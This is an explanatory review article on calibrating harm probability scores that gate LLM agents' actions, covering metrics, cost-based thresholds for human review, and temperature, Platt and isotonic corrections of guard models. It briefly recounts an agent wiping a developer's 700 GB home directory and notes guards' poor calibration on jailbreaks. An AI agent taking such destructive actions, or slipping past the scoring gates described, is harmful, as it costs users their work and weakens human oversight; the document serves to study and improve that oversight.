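# Training and recalibrating the harm probability scores of language-model agents

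## What a harm probability score is and how its accuracy is measured

A harm probability score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely an AI agent's action is to lead to a particular harm. An agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as a browser, a shell or an email account. Before the agent runs a command or sends a message, the agent or a second model that checks its work can score the proposed step. A program or a person can then allow the step, examine it more closely or block it. The score is useful to the extent that it matches how often harm actually occurs. For example, about one in five of all actions scored 0.2 should lead to harm.

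In symbols,

score = P(harm | history, proposed action)

where the history holds the user's request, everything the agent has observed and everything it has already done. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study guardrails that reject an action when its probability of harm may be too high. They treat harm as a yes-or-no event H, and for an agent in state s that considers action a they give one way to compute its probability:

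P(H = 1 | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P(H = 1 | s′), summed over the possible next states s′

The first factor is a forecast of what the action will do, and the second is a judgment about whether the result counts as harm. A scorer can get either one wrong. For example, it may fail to predict that a delete command will follow a link into another folder, or it may predict this correctly but classify the loss of that folder as harmless.

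### Fixing the harm and the time horizon

A harm probability score must specify which harm it predicts and the period over which outcomes will be checked. For example, an agent that has run out of disk space might propose to delete a 40 GB folder of old experiment results. The chance that a running program crashes might be 0.001, the chance that the user loses a file she still wants 0.03, and the chance that the agent oversteps what she allowed it to do 0.3. (These numbers are invented, but a spread that wide is plausible.) The period matters as much as the type of harm. A crash shows up in seconds, but the user may not notice the missing file until she writes up the experiment three months later. If her backups last thirty days, she can restore the file on day ten but not on day forty.

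A clean-up like this went wrong in August 2026. The developer Sebastien Guillemot wanted a script to delete the temporary files his agents left behind, but a test of the script wiped 700 GB, including a week's work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. A score for the event "this command fails to free disk space" would have been very low and correct, despite the lost work.

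A harm score also depends on what the action is compared with. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes causal accounts of harm, on which a decision harms someone if it causes the harm, from counterfactual accounts, on which it harms someone only if they would have been better off without it. Suppose an agent deletes a folder that a nightly job would have deleted anyway. The agent did harm on the causal account but not on the counterfactual one. The counterfactual account seems more natural for a score that helps someone choose between acting and holding back, because holding back can also do damage, for example if the disk fills up and corrupts a database.

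Researchers who forecast harm at a stated horizon must choose whether to predict harm at that step alone or at any point up to it. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted harm at single steps. They asked seven models whether a coming step in a recorded agent run would break a safety rule, up to six actions ahead in digital workflows and three in household tasks. A forecast for the fourth action covered only that action, not the three before it. The forecasts got worse as the horizon lengthened.

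No simple formula converts between the probability that a single action causes harm and the probability that a whole run does. Twenty actions that each carry a 0.02 chance of harm give a 33% chance of at least one harm if the events are independent, 2% if all twenty depend on the same hidden mistake, and 40% if no two harms can happen together. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the same point about task success in their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, using a single coin flip. If two steps both succeed on heads, each has a calibrated score of 0.5 and the run succeeds half the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, both scores are still 0.5 and calibrated, but the run never succeeds. Multiplying the scores gives 0.25 in both cases.

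When a score covers more than the agent's next step, the probability also depends on what the agent does afterwards. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026), which deals with the probability of task success, defines the probability as how often the outcome occurs when the same agent is restarted many times from the same point. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same method for text. It had a model finish a half-written response 16 times and took the share of unsafe completions as the true risk. Doing this with an agent takes more work, because someone has to restore the files, accounts and web pages before each rerun.

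### Two ways to read a score from a model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a raw number z for every candidate. If the prompt asks whether an action is safe or unsafe, the softmax function turns the two relevant numbers into a token probability:

p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

The formula ignores every other token and renormalizes over the two allowed answers. If the model assigns a probability of 0.06 to "unsafe", 0.54 to "safe" and the remaining 0.40 to other openings, the score is 0.06/0.60, or 0.10. The logit of the score, log(p/(1−p)), equals z_unsafe − z_safe, which makes it a convenient scale for later corrections. Token probabilities can be biased towards one answer regardless of the input. *UniGuard* (2026), a paper on guard models (separate models that label prompts, responses or actions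 as safe or unsafe), describes a test for this bias that gives the guard meaningless input and checks whether it still assigns a high probability to SAFE.

The other way is to ask a model for a number. Researchers call the result verbalized confidence, though "stated probability" is plainer. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) includes a typical prompt. An outside model receives the name of a tool, a shortened version of its arguments and some extracted features, and returns a risk level, a score and a reason. The prompt defines 0.0 to 0.3 as safe operations with minimal potential impact, and 0.85 to 1.0 as highly risky or dangerous operations with severe impact. These bands mostly describe how bad the result could be, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean the tool call has a 30% chance of going wrong. Someone would have to convert the score before using it as a probability. Stated numbers can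 also change from one request to the next. *Blind Spots* (2026), which measures models' confidence that they will succeed at terminal tasks, asks five times and takes the mean.

The first number is the probability that the model writes the word "unsafe", and the second is a number that the model writes as text. Neither is guaranteed to match how often harm occurs, so both have to be checked against outcomes.

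### Calibration, discrimination and the usual metrics

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 20 of them cause the named harm. The base rate, the share of all cases in which harm occurs, is 0.02. A scorer that gives every action 0.02 is perfectly calibrated, meaning that for each score it uses, the observed share of harm equals that score. But it doesn't help find the 20 harmful actions because it lacks discrimination, the tendency to score harmful cases higher than harmless ones.

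Plain accuracy is a poor guide when only 2% of cases are harmful, because a scorer that labels everything safe is right 98% of the time. Zhao and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in their models, which could be fairly accurate while missing many of the risky cases.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. Giving every case the same score yields an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. Since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, dividing them all by ten leaves it unchanged.

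Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at the values. It sorts the scores into bins, often ten of equal width, and averages the gap between score and outcome:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |mean score in bin b − share of harm in bin b|

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N the total. The result depends on how the analyst draws the bins, as Lin and colleagues point out, and for rare harms this is serious, because nearly all the scores may land in the lowest bin.

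The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, coded 0 or 1. For the constant scorer it is (20 × 0.98² + 980 × 0.02²)/1,000 = 0.0196. That looks excellent on a scale where 0 is perfect, but it mostly reflects how rare harm is: a scorer that gives every action 0 gets 0.0200. A standard decomposition, which *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies to models that judge safety, separates the parts:

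Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term is the mean squared gap between each score and the true rate of harm among cases with that score. Resolution is the variance of those rates across scores, so it grows when the scores separate dangerous actions from safe ones. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it does not depend on the scorer. For the constant scorer, the three terms are 0, 0 and 0.0196.

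The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting its true belief. If the true probability of harm is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected penalty is q(1−p)² + (1−q)p², which simplifies to (p−q)² + q(1−q). This is smallest only when p = q, so the rule is strictly proper. The absolute error |p − y|, where y is the outcome, is not proper. Its expected value is q(1−p) + (1−q)p, which is smallest at p = 0 for any q below one half, so a forecaster that believed the risk was 2% would get the best expected result by reporting 0. The logarithmic score, called log loss when written as a penalty, is −log p when harm occurs and −log(1−p) when it does not. It is also strictly proper, and its penalties for confident errors are much larger than the Brier score's.

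Two more scorers for the same 1,000 actions show how the metrics can diverge. Both score 500 actions at 0.001 and the other 500 at 0.039. All twenty harms fall in the higher-scored group under the informative scorer and in the lower-scored group under the reversed scorer.

| Scorer | ECE, ten equal bins | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.02 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.098 | 0.50 |
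| Informative | 0 | 0.0192 | 0.084 | 0.76 |
| Reversed | 0 | 0.0207 | 0.159 | 0.24 |

ECE is the same for all three, because every score falls between 0 and 0.1 and the average score is 0.02 in each case. The Brier score ranks them correctly, but by margins that a reader could mistake for noise. Log loss and AUROC show the difference clearly.

The same gaps appear in real data. Raghu and colleagues had an agent state its probability of success throughout 201 runs on Tau2-Bench, a benchmark of conversations with tool use. The stated probabilities clustered around 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. The researchers then applied Platt scaling, a correction that fits a slope and a constant shift to the logit. AUROC moved by 0.010, within noise, while the logarithmic score improved by 5.67 nats (units of natural logarithm). The correction fixed the scale of the probabilities, but they held almost no information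 about which runs would succeed, so the corrected scores were barely better than predicting the base rate for every run.

A model can also rank cases well but give them inaccurate probabilities. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a paper on content classification, the guard models Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the best classifiers, but their confidence is less reliable than that of the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, which has an average ECE of 0.0875. The paper also reports the share of all cases that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence, because these errors do the most harm in use.

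### When to act on a score

Suppose a harm would cost 1,000 dollars, a human check costs 5 dollars, and a check always catches the harm. If the probability of harm is p, letting the action run unchecked costs 1,000p dollars on average. The check is worthwhile when 1,000p exceeds 5, which is when p exceeds 0.005. In general, the threshold is the cost of the check divided by the cost of the harm.

Running all 1,000 actions unchecked would cost 20,000. The constant scorer puts every action above the threshold, so a human checks them all, at a cost of 5,000. The informative scorer sends only the harmful half to a human and costs 2,500. Although its ECE is 0, the reversed scorer sends the harmless half instead and costs 22,500, which is more than having no scorer.

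Most of the errors that matter therefore involve small probabilities. An action with a true risk of 0.6 and a score of 0.9 gets a check either way, so the error makes no difference. An action with a true risk of 0.02 and a score of 0.001 skips the check, so the expected loss is 20 instead of the 5 from running the check. Yet the Brier score penalizes the first error about 250 times as much as the second (0.3² against 0.019²). On the logit scale, the second error is larger (3.0 against 1.8).

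Small probabilities are also the hardest to verify. If a perfectly calibrated scorer gives 1,000 actions a score of 0.005, about five of them should cause harm, but chance alone will often produce anywhere from one to nine harmful actions.

Real checks miss some harms, and harms differ in size. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, account for both with a rule that picks the response with the lowest expected total cost for each tool call. If a check leaves a fraction γ of the risk, the threshold rises to the check's cost divided by (1−γ) times the cost of harm. Their simulation assumes γ = 0.04 for human approval and 0.42 for automatic verification, which would raise the threshold to 0.0052 and 0.0086 respectively with the costs above. They also point out that a read-only search and an irreversible transfer can have the same 20% chance of error but need different treatment. In the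 simulation, 14.75% of runs had a harmful side effect when the gate ranked actions by probability of failure alone. Ranking by probability times consequence, with the same amount of computation, cut that to 5.82% but sent 12.6% of actions to human approval instead of 6.9%. Because the simulation assumes how effective each check is, the result supports the form of the rule more than the numbers.

Lin and colleagues add that the decision should be based on the gain from stepping in compared with carrying on. Opening the wrong file and emailing the wrong person may be equally likely, but only the first is easy to undo.

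### What researchers have measured

Researchers have directly tested agents' harm forecasts less often than two related quantities. One is an agent's confidence that it will succeed at its task. For example, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found agents that predicted 77% success and achieved 22%. The other is a classifier's confidence that a piece of text is unsafe, which Huang and colleagues and *Safety Reconstructed* measure.

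An agent's confidence that it will succeed is a poor indicator of harm, because it can finish its task and do damage along the way. Without a predictive guardrail, GPT-5.6-Terra completed 97.5% of its tasks in one household benchmark that Zhao and colleagues used, but only 27.5% counted as confirmed safe successes.

The direct tests also have gaps. Zhao and colleagues collected yes-or-no forecasts and reported accuracy, precision (the share of warnings that were right) and recall (the share of risky cases caught), none of which measures calibration. *ProbGuard* (2025), which shares only its name with the system of Huang and colleagues, uses a statistical model of the agent's behavior to forecast violations in robotics and driving. *NEXUS* (2026) does calibrate a risk score for agents' tool plans, but only on 428 synthetic cases. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*,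 Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that no major model release since GPT-4 has included an explicit evaluation of calibration, and they want agent benchmarks to report calibration alongside task success.

Developers whose score does not match outcomes can respond in four ways. They can correct it after training, using labeled cases to fit a function that converts raw scores to better ones. They can train a scorer on the recorded outcomes of agent runs. They can use reinforcement learning to reward a model for stating probabilities that match outcomes. Or they can stop treating the score as a probability and control the decisions directly, for instance with a threshold that keeps measured harm under a limit. Three questions remain in dispute: whether token probabilities or stated numbers are the better starting signal, how training for caution affects the scores, and whether a correction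 that works with one set of tools and environments still works with another.

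## The case for correcting scores after training

The easiest way to fix a score that doesn't match outcomes is to leave the model alone and correct the number. Supporters of this approach point out that language models have already learned a good deal about which actions are dangerous. If a model scores most harmful actions above most harmless ones, the main problem is the scale of its scores, which a function with one or two fitted constants can correct. The weights stay fixed, so the agent plans, writes and refuses exactly as before, and nobody has to repeat the tests that a retrained model would need. If the correction turns out to be wrong, a developer can refit it in minutes or remove it.

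*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also gives a reason to expect the scale to be at fault. It found that large image and text classifiers were more accurate than older ones but much more overconfident. Once a network labels nearly all its training cases correctly, further training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence. In one image classifier, the error rate on new cases fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those cases got worse.

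Some recent guard models are also overconfident. On the seven content-safety benchmarks in *Safety Reconstructed*, Llama Guard 4 has an average log loss of 1.69, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by answering 0.5 every time. Llama Guard 3 has a log loss of only 0.47, but its ECE of 9.5% isn't far below Llama Guard 4's 12.7%, so a minority of very confident errors probably accounts for most of Llama Guard 4's loss. Moving every score far enough toward 0.5 would cut that loss by more than half without changing any labels.

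### Temperature, slope and shift

Temperature scaling softens scores by dividing the logit z by one fitted constant T:

corrected score = σ(z / T), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The function σ turns a logit back into a probability. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes scores away from it. To fit T, a developer collects labeled cases that the model did not train on and picks the value that gives the lowest log loss on them. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this loss is a convex function of 1/T, so a simple search will find the minimum.

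Fitting T fails when the raw scores put every calibration case on the correct side of 0.5. The loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes all scores to 0 or 1. This matters for agents because it could easily happen with a small sample of clear-cut actions. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding values of T below 1 or adding a little smoothing.

They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes which label the model prefers. This guarantee is attractive, but it means temperature cannot remove a constant bias towards "harmful". For example, a raw score of 0.80 has a logit of 1.39. At T = 2 the logit falls to 0.69 and the score to 0.67. At T = 10 the score is 0.53, and no temperature brings it below 0.5. If only 35% of the actions that a model scores at 0.80 lead to harm, the developer has to subtract from the logit instead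 of dividing it. Subtracting 2 gives a logit of −0.61 and a score of 0.35.

Platt scaling allows this by fitting two constants:

corrected score = σ(a × z + b)

The slope a plays the same role as 1/T, and the shift b multiplies the odds of harm by exp(b). With a = 1 and b = −2, every action with a raw score between 0.50 and 0.88 gets a corrected score below 0.5. The agent behaves as before, but a gate that blocks actions scoring above 0.5 now lets these through.

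The shift matters even more when harm is rare, because temperature pulls scores towards 0.5 rather than the base rate. At T = 2, a raw score of 0.001 becomes 0.031. If the threshold for a check is 0.005, as in the earlier cost example, this action now goes to a human when it previously did not, and so does every action with a raw score between about 0.000025 and 0.005. Temperature scaling preserves decisions only when the threshold is 0.5, and a sensible threshold for agent actions is usually far lower.

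Two constants sound cheap to fit, but the cost depends on how many harms the labeled set contains. If 2% of actions cause harm, 100 labeled actions include about two harms, and the standard error of the fitted shift is about 0.7 even if the slope is known. This leaves the odds of harm uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Getting the standard error down to 0.1 takes about 5,000 labeled actions. (A change in the base rate after fitting calls for a further shift.)

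Neither method needs access to the model's internals if the model states a probability, since the developer can compute a logit from that number. Raghu and colleagues did this with their agent's stated chances of success. A stated probability of 1.00 has an infinite logit, so the developer must first replace it with a value such as 0.99.

### Isotonic regression and what no monotone map can do

Platt scaling assumes that the raw and corrected logits lie on a straight line. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should never mean a lower risk. It fits the non-decreasing step function f that minimizes

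Σ (f(raw score) − outcome)²

The usual algorithm sorts the cases by raw score and merges neighboring groups whenever the lower-scored group has the higher rate of harm. Suppose six actions, from lowest score to highest, have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges them, and the corrected scores are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

Isotonic regression can follow irregular errors that Platt's single curve cannot, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that it needs more labeled data to avoid overfitting. In the example, two harmless cases were enough to produce a corrected score of exactly 0. Larger samples have the same problem at the low end. If none of the 300 lowest-scored actions caused harm, isotonic regression gives them all 0, although a true risk of 1%, twice the threshold for a check, would produce the same result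 about one time in twenty.

A score with few distinct values limits every method. *ConformalGuard* (2026) finds that language models used as classifiers without task-specific training often give only a handful of different scores. If a model only writes 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00, a map from old scores to new ones can produce only three values, however many labels are used to fit it.

These maps also cannot improve the ranking. A strictly increasing map keeps the order of every pair of cases, so AUROC stays the same. The flat steps of isotonic regression can turn a wrongly ordered pair into a tie, which AUROC counts as half correct, but they cannot reverse the order. If an agent scores a routine backup above a leak of customer data, no such correction will make the leak score higher. This is why the method suits a model that already ranks dangers well and did little for the agent that Raghu and colleagues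 tested.

### Corrections that need no labels

Two other methods estimate the shift without recorded outcomes. Researchers developed both to make prompted language models more accurate, so the methods are partly meant to change which label gets the highest probability.

Contextual calibration measures the model's bias towards one label on an empty input, such as "N/A" or a single space. It then divides each label's probability by its probability on the empty input and rescales the results to sum to 1. For two labels this is a shift:

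corrected logit = z − z_empty

The calibration method in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) raised the accuracy of a 175-billion-parameter model from 43.9% to 73.9% on a news-sorting task with no examples in the prompt.

Batch calibration replaces the empty input with real ones. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, average the model's probabilities over a batch of unlabeled inputs and treat the average as the bias to remove:

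corrected logit = z − log(b_unsafe / b_safe)

where b_unsafe and b_safe are the average probabilities of the two labels. This moves the middle of the batch to about 0.5, which is reasonable if half the cases are harmful. For an agent whose actions cause harm 2% of the time, it would be a disaster. A scorer that correctly gave every action 0.02 would have a batch average of 0.02, and batch calibration would turn every score into 0.5.

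| Method | What it fits | Data it needs | Can it move a score across 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One divisor | Labeled cases | No |
| Platt scaling | Slope and shift | Labeled cases, including enough harms | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | Step function | Many labeled cases | Yes |
| Contextual calibration | Shift | An empty input | Yes |
| Batch calibration | Shift | Unlabeled cases | Yes |

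### Nine guard models before and after correction

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares three of these methods on nine guard models and 12 datasets. All nine guards classify models' responses, and six also classify users' prompts. The methods adjust a guard's confidence in its own label, which is computed from token probabilities. This confidence is different from the probability that an agent's action causes harm.

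Because of this difference, the ECE of a guard's confidence can completely miss a constant bias towards "harmful". Suppose a guard gives half its cases a harm score of 0.8, and 60% of these are harmful. It gives the other half 0.2, and none are harmful. Its confidence in its label is 0.8 in every case, and its labels are right 80% of the time overall, so the ECE of its confidence is zero. Yet it overstates the risk by 20 percentage points in both groups.

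Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them, and applied it to all the other datasets. They used a space as the empty input for contextual calibration and the whole test set as the batch for batch calibration. The table gives each guard's ECE in percent, averaged over seven datasets for prompts and four for responses.

| Guard | Prompts: raw | Temp. | Context. | Batch | Responses: raw | Temp. | Context. | Batch |
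|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| Aegis-Guard-D | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| Aegis-Guard-P | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
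| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| HarmB-Llama | – | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| HarmB-Mistral | – | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |
| Mean | 21.1 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 25.7 | 21.3 | 19.8 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

These gains are modest for a method that its supporters say is enough. The temperatures borrowed from XSTest lowered ECE in 46 of the 72 combinations of guard and other dataset and raised it in the remaining 26. MD-Judge, which had the best-calibrated raw scores for responses, became less calibrated on all four datasets.

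Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works best for prompts, where it lowered the average ECE of five guards out of six. But two of the seven prompt datasets contain only harmful prompts, and on these any increase in the probability of "unsafe" looks like an improvement. WildGuard gives a blank input a 99.5% chance of being safe, so contextual calibration multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by 199, which turns a raw score of 0.01 into 0.67. WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on one of the all-harmful sets but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on the OpenAI Moderation set, where most prompts are safe. Without the two all-harmful sets, contextual calibration lowers the average ECE of only two guards, Llama-Guard and Aegis-Guard-D.

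Labels from the same source as the test data helped more. The researchers refitted the temperatures of the three Llama guards on 100 examples from WildGuardMix, a collection with separate test prompts and responses. On the test prompts, this lowered Llama-Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the XSTest temperature had lowered it only to 26.0%. Llama-Guard3's ECE fell from 20.5% to 16.4%, compared with 20.4% using the XSTest temperature. On the test responses, the XSTest temperature had raised Llama-Guard3's ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, but the new temperature lowered it to 8.6%.

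An ECE of 16% to 20% is still poor, perhaps because a single temperature softens "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts by the same rule, although their error rates differ. Llama-Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the safe ones. About a third of its "safe" verdicts were therefore wrong, compared with about 7% of its "unsafe" verdicts. Platt scaling adds a shift that could treat the two verdicts differently, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

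Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety rules, were harder still. On a set of such attacks, the six prompt classifiers had a mean ECE of 50.8%. Temperature scaling lowered it to 49.1% and contextual calibration to 43.9%, while batch calibration raised it to 54.2%. The guards did better on the responses to the attacks, with a mean of 20.3% before correction, 18.1% after temperature scaling, 24.6% after contextual calibration and 17.9% after batch calibration. The source of the responses also mattered. Llama-Guard's ECE was 10.5% on answers from Llama2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar, and the borrowed temperature only changed these to 8.9% and 46.9%. (Each of these groups has fewer than 70 answers, so the individual figures are noisy.)

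One of the paper's tests found a fault that rescaling the scores cannot fix. The researchers gave the Llama guards a blank response and asked whether it was safe. Llama-Guard3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% when the user's prompt was safe and 16.4% when it was unsafe. The guard was partly scoring the prompt instead of the response. An agent's scorer with the same fault would rate a harmless refusal as dangerous because the request was dangerous.

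### One temperature per model in Safety-Flag

The best results for temperature scaling come from *Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026). It puts seven safety benchmarks into one format, with 198 to 200 items from each, about half of them harmful and half benign. The benchmarks cover harmful answers, innocent prompts that sound dangerous, everyday moral judgments, jailbreaks, offensive dialogue and hateful statements about groups. Two models from different companies relabeled 150 items as a check, and both agreed closely with the original labels.

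Six general-purpose models, four guards and three reference models judged the same items. The general-purpose models chose between A (flag the content) and B (leave it alone), and Hu took the renormalized token probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. As in the guard study, this is confidence in a label for a piece of text.

All six general-purpose models were overconfident, but they erred in different directions. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Hu then fitted one temperature per model on half of the pooled items and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this over 20 random splits.

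| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | T | ECE before | ECE after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 3.2× |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 6.0× |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 5.0× |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 3.5× |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 4.1× |
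| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 2.8× |

For five of the six models, one constant brought ECE to about 0.05 or below. That is far better than in the guard study, most likely because the items used for fitting and testing came from the same seven benchmarks. It also helped that half the items were harmful, which makes 0.5 the base rate, so pulling scores towards 0.5 moves them in the right direction.

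Temperature scaling does not stop Llama-3.1-8B from flagging benign items. Before correction, the model's ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. Some of that difference would appear even with perfect calibration. For example, if a scorer gives 0.7 to ten items and seven are harmful, its ECE on the three harmless ones is 0.7. But the gap is this large mostly because the model flags nearly everything. It gets only 15% of benign items right, and confidence in a two-way choice cannot fall below 0.5, so no temperature can bring the ECE on benign items below about 0.35. At T = 9, a raw score of 0.99 for "flag" becomes 0.62, but the model still flags the same 85% of benign items.

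Hu concludes that the choice of model determines the balance of false alarms and misses, which is true if the threshold stays at 0.5 and temperature is the only correction. A developer could also fit a shift to the scores, or move the threshold, to reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. How much one error rises as the other falls depends on how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones, which varies a lot between models. When a human reviews the least confident half of the items, the error rate on the rest falls from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. Temperature scaling doesn't change either result.

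Changing the model helped Llama more than temperature scaling did. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version with further training in step-by-step reasoning, flagged 16.5% of benign items and missed 20.8% of harmful ones. Its ECE without correction was 0.109, slightly better than the original model's after temperature scaling.

The four guards raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model and had lower ECE, but ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%. Hu also swapped the letters of the two options for four models on three benchmarks. The swap reversed the direction of the model's errors in four of the 12 cases. On the moral judgments, OLMo-2-7B went from missing 80% of harmful items to missing 2%, while its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%. A shift fitted before the swap would have made the scores worse after it, so a correction is as specific to the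 prompt as it is to the model.

### A corrected risk score for agents' plans

The score in *NEXUS* comes closer to a harm probability, because it rates what an agent proposes to do. Before any tool runs, a logistic regression scores the plan from nine features, including the number of steps, the estimated cost, the number of network and database operations, and whether any step is irreversible, deletes something or touches sensitive data. Platt scaling then corrects the score. On 128 test plans, this correction lowered ECE from 0.085 to 0.013 and the Brier score from 0.051 to 0.041. Isotonic regression did slightly better on both (0.012 and 0.038), but the researchers chose Platt scaling because they had only about 60 plans to fit the correction on and expected it to be more stable.

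These results are weak evidence about real harm. The 428 cases come from nine templates, and each label records what the template was meant to represent, not what happened when an agent carried out the plan. Of the 128 test plans, 103 are unsafe, a base rate of 80%. The reported split sizes add up to 491, not 428. An ECE of 0.013 over 128 plans amounts to a discrepancy of less than two plans, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

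The score is also poor at separating safe plans from unsafe ones. Used alone with a threshold of 0.70, it catches 37.9% of the unsafe plans and flags none of the safe ones. That leaves 89 plans below 0.70, of which 64 (72%) are unsafe. An ECE of 0.013 is possible only if nearly all 89 scores are just under 0.70, in which case the score hardly distinguishes the 25 safe plans from the 64 unsafe ones.

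Fixed rules catch 94.2% of unsafe plans in *NEXUS*, and changing the score's thresholds makes almost no difference to that figure. The score matters mainly when exactly one critical rule has fired, because it then determines whether the system blocks the plan or asks the user. It correctly moved 35 of the 128 plans from "ask" to "block", which raised the share of correct responses from 36.7% to 64.1%. The system did much worse on AgentHarm, a benchmark in which harmful and harmless tasks often use the same tools. The score's nine features look alike for both kinds of task, so no correction of the score could separate them.

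### A different temperature for each case

A single map assigns the same risk to every action with the same raw score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* suggests that the same raw score from a reward model, which grades answers during training, may mean one thing for a coding question and another for creative writing. Similarly, a raw harm score of 0.1 might be too high for web searches and too low for shell commands. A developer could fit a separate map for each tool. This could even improve the overall ranking, because it uses information that the score lacks, but each tool would need its own labeled harms.

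Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to get the same benefit without dividing up the data. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, they added a small network that uses the model's internal state to predict a temperature for each token. They trained it on general instructions and answers. The training rewarded confidence in the model's most probable token when that token was correct, and pushed the probabilities towards an even spread when it was wrong. This scaling never changes which token is most probable, but it can change how different cases rank against each other. A score of 0.9 falls to 0.63 at a temperature of 4, which puts it below a score of 0.8 left unchanged by a temperature of 1.

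The tests measured confidence in answers to questions, not in forecasts of harm. For Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, ECE fell from 0.298 to 0.125, while a single temperature lowered it only to 0.270. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, ECE fell from 0.507 to 0.197, compared with 0.492 for a single temperature. The gain was smaller for Qwen-7b-Chat on trivia questions, where ECE fell from 0.272 to 0.254.

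The latest version of the idea no longer keeps the model fixed. Jin, Wang and colleagues argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) that a temperature fitted in one domain rarely suits another, and that it may be easier to train a model for which one setting works in every domain. Their method, CALM, is bilevel, with one optimization nested inside another. The inner one fine-tunes the model to give correct answers, using a loss with an adjustable scale and shift for every token in the vocabulary. The outer one chooses those scales and shifts to make the model's predictions on held-out inputs as spread out as possible, which counteracts overconfidence and needs no labels.

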